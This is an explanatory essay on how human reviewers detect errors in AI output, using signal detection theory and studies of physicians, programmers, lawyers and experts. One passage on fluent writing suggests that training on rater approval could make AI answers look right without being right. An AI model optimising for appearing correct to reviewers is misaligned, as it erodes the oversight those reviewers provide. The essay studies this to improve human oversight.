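Now suppose a reviewer is right with probability p on every case and the AI is right with probability a. The reviewer should follow the AI when its confidence implies a better than p chance of being right, and otherwise keep their own answer. Translated into the notation used for reviewers, the solution is

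d′ = s

c = ln { [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)] } / s

A reviewer who has only the score therefore can't be more discerning than the score allows. With calibrated scores, the reviewer knows where to put the threshold, but calibration can't raise this limit because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order. The formula for c is still ln β / d′.

The final accuracy under this rule is

aH + p [a(1 − H) + (1 − a)(1 − F)]

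The first term covers the correct AI answers that the reviewer accepts, and the second covers the cases where the reviewer replaces the AI's answer with their own.

To test the idea, Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch three-second animations of colored dots and say which of four colors was most common. After answering, participants saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own, and then learned the correct answer. Each person worked with the same AI, one of five, for all 100 trials. On their own, participants were right about 55% of the time. The table compares their final accuracy with the accuracy the formula gives for someone who has a 55% chance of being right on every trial.

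| AI's accuracy | AUC | d′ from confidence alone | Calculated final accuracy | Actual final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | .50 | 0 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | .76 | 1.0 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | .89 | 1.7 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | .99 | 3.3 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | .99 | 3.3 | 77% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy held at 66%, better ranking added 11 percentage points. The AI in the last row was wrong nearly half the time, but people did better with it than with three of the four more accurate AIs because they could tell when to ignore it.

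The calculated figures aren't strict upper limits. Participants' confidence in their own answers varied, and someone who knows when they are likely to be wrong can do better than the formula suggests. An expert can also inspect the AI's output. If an expert's own evidence gives a d′ of 1.1 and the confidence score is independent evidence with an s of 1.0, the best combined d′ is √(1.1² + 1.0²), or about 1.5. The combined value is lower if the AI is unsure about the same cases as the expert.

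Reviewers also have to use the scores well. The participants in this experiment got feedback after every trial, so they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also saw the AI's probabilities, but combined them badly with their own reading.

### Asking a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer

Berger and colleagues propose to stop showing people the AI's advice. In their procedure, called the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

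Their model shows when this should beat advice. For yes-or-no questions, let p be a person's accuracy and a the AI's, and assume that their errors are unrelated and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. Then

accuracy with advice = pa + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)aH

accuracy with a tiebreaker = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

In both formulas, the three terms cover, in order, cases where the person and the AI are both right, cases where only the person is right, and cases where only the AI is right. H and F here refer only to disagreements. The tiebreaker replaces both 1 − F and H with p, because the second person only has to answer the original question, not judge the advice. That person is equivalent to the reviewer who checks an answer by working it out again, with a d′ of 2z(p) and a neutral threshold.

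Berger and colleagues compared the two procedures on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The tiebreaker was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data.

This is because, in disagreements, a tiebreaker sided with the AI far more often than people who received advice did, whether the AI was right or wrong.

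| How disagreements were settled | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the advice | .34 | .20 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Second person, without seeing it | .71 | .53 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

So most of the gain comes from a lower threshold. The second person is hardly better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but has no first answer to defend. Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of advice to both poor discernment and excessive caution, and these averages suggest that the tiebreaker mainly corrects the caution. An advised person who kept the same discernment and lowered c to −0.3 would do almost as well as the second person. But it is hard to get people to do that, given how little the instruction in Peters and Scharlau's experiments changed participants' behavior.

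The 4.45-point gain is over people with advice, and the averages suggest that the tiebreaker is no more accurate than the AI. The tiebreaker settles about 21 of every 34 disagreements correctly, as would someone who always took the AI's side. Results for single datasets differ from this average, and a hospital may still want a person to approve each decision.

In about 10 of every 100 cases, the first person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, and a tiebreaker never sees those cases. These shared mistakes also make the formula overestimate accuracy. With average accuracies of 69% for people and 77% for the AI, it predicts that the tiebreaker procedure would be right 81% of the time, but the rates above give only 77%. The formula is better at predicting which procedure will be more accurate, and did so correctly in 37 of 41 comparisons.

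### When the tiebreaker does worse

The tiebreaker procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, the tiebreaker would be more accurate overall only if the AI were right more than about 53% of the time.

The tiebreaker's skill matters too. On average, high, middle and low performers did 1.9, 3.2 and 8 points better as the first person in a tiebreaker procedure than with advice. But the procedure did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the tiebreaker was a low performer, and 6 to 17 points better when the tiebreaker was a high performer. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving the most skilled people for the tiebreaker role.

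The tiebreaker is also a poor choice when people can barely do the task, because a second near-random judgment is a bad way to settle a disagreement with an accurate AI. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time without help, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The tiebreaker still beat plain advice, but three forms of advice with added explanations or accuracy figures beat the tiebreaker by 1 to 6 points.

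This change requires an extra judgment in 22% to 49% of cases according to the main results, although the paper's table puts the lowest figure at 20%, for experts judging colonoscopy videos. The advice procedure used only one person per case, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in the amount of human work. Berger and colleagues didn't test whether two people who both see the AI's advice would do as well.

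No one in these datasets acted as a tiebreaker, either. Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by pairing answers that people had given alone. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and would see mostly contested cases. They might take more care with such cases, or they might guess which answer came from the AI and lose the independence the procedure depends on.

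## Reviewing AI-written text, code and diagnoses

Whether a lesion is cancer has only two answers, so a second person can break a tie. A written report can be right on one page and wrong on the next, and can leave something out. We can still apply signal detection theory to such output, but only if we treat each claim separately and allow for reviewers who look things up.

### Forty claims in one report

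Suppose a report makes 40 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%. A reviewer who sent back every report with an error would therefore send back about 55% of such reports, even though nearly all the claims in them would be right.

A reviewer's own mistakes accumulate in the same way. Someone who wrongly objects to 2% of right claims will object to something in 55% of flawless reports. This reviewer looks like a skeptic when H is counted by report (.45), but H is .98 when counted by claim. Reviewers therefore have to be asked to accept or reject each claim.

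Real claims are rarely independent, because an early mistake often leads to later ones. If errors came in blocks of four claims, the report would have ten chances to go wrong instead of 40, and 82% of reports would have no errors. Finding one error is then a good reason to check the claims that depend on it.

False claims also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a medical summary contains nine misspelled names and one wrong dose, and a reviewer catches everything except the dose. F is only .10, but if the wrong dose does as much harm as 90 misspelled names, the reviewer has let through 91% of the harm. It is better to compute H and F separately for serious and trivial claims than to pool them, since a reviewer can be discerning about one kind and careless about the other.

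Omissions don't fit the table, because there is no claim to accept or reject. A reviewer has to notice that the report lacks something a good one would include, much as a radiologist has to notice a cancer that the software didn't mark.

### A quick look, then a check that takes time

A reviewer of AI-written text or code can often check it by opening the cited source, running the program or recomputing the figure, whereas a radiologist who has studied a scan usually can't do much more to find out whether the AI is right. A reviewer who makes these checks will catch errors that an equally skilled reviewer who only reads will miss, so discernment in this kind of review depends partly on effort.

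A two-stage model describes this. The reviewer first glances at a claim and accepts it if it looks good enough. Otherwise, they check it and use the result to decide whether to accept it. How good a claim must look to skip the check is a second threshold, separate from the one for accepting or rejecting.

Let V_W be the share of wrong claims that the reviewer checks and V_R the share of right ones. If a check exposes a share r of wrong claims and wrongly condemns a share e of right ones, then

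F = 1 − r × V_W

H = 1 − e × V_R

The table shows one invented reviewer working through the 40-claim report under four policies. The reviewer's first impressions have a d′ of 1, r is .95, and e is .02.

| Policy | Claims checked | H | F | Computed d′ | Computed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on first impressions alone | 0 | .69 | .31 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Check what looks doubtful | 7 | .997 | .53 | 2.7 | −1.4 |
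| Check about half | 20 | .99 | .20 | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| Check everything | 40 | .98 | .05 | 3.7 | −0.2 |

The reviewer's skill at spotting errors is the same in every row, yet d′ ranges from 1.0 to 3.7. If an experiment rushes people or bars them from outside sources, its d′ will be something like the first row's, which may be far below what they could achieve at their desks. An experiment can also overestimate d′, because people who know they are being studied may check claims that they would accept without checking when busy.

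d′ can be misleading, as the second row shows. This reviewer misses more than half of the errors but still has a d′ of 2.7, because they hardly ever reject a correct claim. The formula for d′ assumes a single threshold, which doesn't fit someone who works in two stages, so F is more informative here.

Under the model, the value of telling reviewers to be careful also depends on whether they can check the output. When they can't, added doubt mostly makes them reject more of everything. If doubt instead moves the reviewer from the second row to the third, F falls from .53 to .20 and H falls by less than a point, but the reviewer makes 13 more checks per report.

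Whether a check is worth it depends on the harm an error would do. The reviewer should check when

chance that the claim is wrong, given the first look > cost of the check / (r × cost of missing the error)

If a check takes three minutes and a missed error wastes five hours, the reviewer should check any claim with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. For the reviewer in the table, that means about 57% of claims. If a missed error wastes only one hour, the threshold rises to about 5%, and only 7% of claims are worth checking.

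Instructions in an experiment can move this second threshold. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of business users who judged AI-written data analysis, primed and paid participants to distrust the AI, in order to control for over-reliance and isolate their ability to verify. This is a sensible way to measure how well people can verify when they try, but it provides less evidence about how often they would try at work.

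### Physicians with flawed advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the investigators planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

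Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the reasoning. The group given unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The two groups ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

Those averages mix flawed cases with sound ones. If the second group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of the flawed ones, a drop of 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the drop among those who did consult it was about 41 points, even though they had taken the course.

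However, the scores don't give H or F, so they can't separate discernment from skepticism. Wrong advice was also compared with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap is help that the group given wrong advice didn't get.

Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These are also overall scores, so they could reflect physicians rejecting right answers or asking the model poor questions.

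*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of ways to reduce this bias. Seventy-two physicians trained to use AI worked through six cases with output from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light that the investigators derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

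The traffic light could have raised discernment because it varied by case. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could only have shifted the physicians' general readiness to believe ChatGPT. The trial tested both together. Because half of the advice was wrong, a stricter threshold for accepting it might have raised scores without any gain in discernment.

### Citations that seemed to support a wrong answer

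*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which both kinds of mistake occurred. The researchers built an assistant called CORA, which answers dermatology questions and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not plant CORA's errors.

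Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, going by the published counts.

The interesting cases are the 219 in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. Here H is the share of CORA's right answers that initially wrong physicians adopted, and F is the share of their own right answers that physicians gave up when CORA was wrong. d′ and c are calculated from the counts.

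| Disagreements | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | .64 | .35 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| At least one passage seemed to support CORA | .77 | .65 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| No passage seemed to support CORA | .34 | .08 | 1.0 | +0.9 |

These physicians weren't biased either way overall, which Chanda and colleagues consider a strength. But CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements, while the physicians ended up right in 141, so they would have been right more often if they had favored CORA.

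Apparent support shifted the threshold, c, by about 1.5 standard deviations, too much to be easily explained by chance. Physicians who saw a supporting passage accepted most of CORA's answers, right or wrong, and those who saw none rejected most of them. Discernment, d′, also looks lower with apparent support, but the two values of F are based on 23 and 25 decisions, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

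In the two-stage model, reading the passages is the check, and it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. In these disagreements, physicians saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones (d′ = 0.6). A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. The investigators had also asked the physicians not to consult textbooks or colleagues, so a physician with doubts had no better check. In a clinic, a physician with doubts might consult those sources if there was time.

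The low H for answers without apparent support is consistent with what doctors say about themselves. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians are often skeptical of language models because they cannot see how the model got its evidence. Because of that skepticism, these physicians missed 33 of the 50 correct answers that came without a convincing passage. However, the passages were not randomly assigned, so answers without apparent support may have looked weaker for other reasons.

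### Programmers judging AI-written tests

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each paired with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that specifies what a correct result must look like and raises an error if the result doesn't match. Half of the assertions were wrong.

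The programmers accepted 73.9% of the right assertions and rejected 49.0% of the wrong ones. With an H of .74 and an F of .51, d′ is 0.6 and c is −0.3. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

Programming experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions and use of language models made no detectable difference. Most participants reported one to ten years of programming, so the sample had few veterans, and ten judgments per person is a noisy measure. The study could therefore have missed a modest advantage for experts, but Kaufman and Murali found nothing close to the gap between radiologists and other physicians reading the same X-rays.

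The totals also hide large differences between functions. These three come from a handful that the researchers picked because they were extreme.

| Function | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | .92 | .90 | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| match_parens | .18 | .18 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| any_int | .82 | .25 | 1.6 | −0.1 |

Each rate is based on only about 14 answers, but the same group of programmers looks like blanket accepters on the first function and blanket skeptics on the second. A threshold measured on a handful of outputs may depend more on those outputs than on the reviewer.

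The first function, `common`, returns the numbers that two lists share, each listed once. The wrong assertion looks sensible but expects a number twice if it appears twice in the first list. Nine in ten programmers accepted it. Trying it on the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] exposes the error, because the assertion expects 1 twice and the function returns it once. This is the kind of check the two-stage model describes.

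The programmers who caught errors seem to have done more of this. They took 123 seconds on average to catch a wrong assertion, while those who accepted one took 97. Rejecting is not slower in itself, since right assertions took about as long to reject (108 seconds) as to accept (103). In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. When they judged an assertion to be wrong, they usually worked through an example that would break it (18 of 29 times), but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. They seldom did this for an assertion that looked fine at first. Of the 12 judgments that drew on gut feeling, 7 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38.

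Some assertions were correct but tested only part of what the function should do. Programmers' ratings of completeness correlated weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch, so the programmers had some ability to spot omissions, but not much.

AI reviewers seem to err in the other direction. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 language models reviewed code that describes computer chips. They rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs and rejected 13% of the correct modules, which makes it strict but highly discerning. The weakest models rejected more than half of the correct modules, so programmers using one of them would have to dismiss frequent false alarms.

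### Objecting without changing one's answer

Open-ended work also makes it less clear what counts as a rejection. In *EduPanel*, experts scored teaching videos themselves before checking the AI's ratings. They could then object to the AI's score, revise their own, or both. Their objections separated planted errors from correct outputs fairly well. In 77% of comparisons between the two, the experts agreed less with the planted error, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0. Their acceptances and rejections alone gave a similar d′ of 1.1.

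The experts were less discerning in their revisions, changing 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct output. The 21% is not a great concern, because they were right to leave a score alone after a planted error and usually did. But the 17% means that they seldom revised their scores after seeing a correct AI score, even though their own were off by nearly a point on average. An investigator would have found almost no discernment in these experts by recording only revisions, and would have missed how little they used good advice by recording only objections.

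### Court cases that record only missed errors

The best-known failures come from law. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a senior Australian barrister who apologized to the Supreme Court of Victoria because submissions in a murder case cited judgments that an AI had invented. In early American cases of this kind, lawyers told courts that they hadn't known an AI could make things up, or that they had thought it was something like a legal database.

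Such cases include only the errors that lawyers missed. Lawyers leave no record when they delete an invented judgment, or when they delete a real one by mistake. Without knowing how often each happens, nobody can say whether lawyers are undiscerning, too trusting or neither, or whether senior lawyers do better than junior ones.

The two-stage model suggests that these lawyers put the chance of an invented case near zero, so no check seemed worth the time. Poor legal judgment is an unlikely cause, because looking up a case is easy and almost perfectly reliable. Someone who has learned that AI can invent cases needs no new legal skill to catch the next one.

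Other errors take longer to find, such as an argument that goes further than its authorities support. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer has to decide what to check without any data on where the tool tends to fail. An ethics opinion, Opinion 512, allows lighter checking if earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on the results, but many lawyers can't run such tests, and the models keep changing. Of the quantities in the rule for when to check, these lawyers know the effort of checking and can guess the harm from an error, but they don't know how likely an error is.

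### Does fluent writing lower discernment?

There is a good theoretical reason to think so. If wrong claims are as well written as right ones, the two curves of first impressions move closer together, and the reviewer checks fewer of the wrong claims. Suppose polish moves the wrong claims half a standard deviation up the scale for the reviewer who checks what looks doubtful. The share of wrong claims checked falls from 50% to 31%, and F rises from .53 to .71, without any change in the reviewer. Training a model on people's approval could have this effect, since it rewards answers that look right to raters.

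People seem to rely on poor quality to spot invented content, and polish removes that cue. In the survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of respondents who had encountered invented content said poor quality was the main sign of it, though this covers only the inventions they noticed. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers about research papers, and five raised concerns about plausible but wrong statements that would mislead non-experts. The researchers also saw padding that obscured the central error and made it harder to verify.

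An assistant's confident tone does little to help a reviewer spot errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three assistants on 60 cases in Indian contract law. Meta AI was wrong with high confidence in 31.7% of them, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. Meta AI's confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10, so there was little room for its wrong answers to sound less confident than its right ones.

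There is less evidence on how this affects reviewers. Some of the assertions that the programmers judged came with a plain-English comment, but comments brought no overall benefit. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% with no comment, yet these incomplete comments raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. That difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. However, this experiment varied how complete the comments were, and the CORA experiment varied apparent support, so neither tested the effect of writing quality alone.

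The claim that fluency lowers discernment is plausible but largely untested in these studies. The closest result, from CORA, is a large shift in threshold and an uncertain shift in d′. A direct test would present the same right and wrong claims in plain and in polished prose, let reviewers open the sources, and record which claims they checked and which they accepted.
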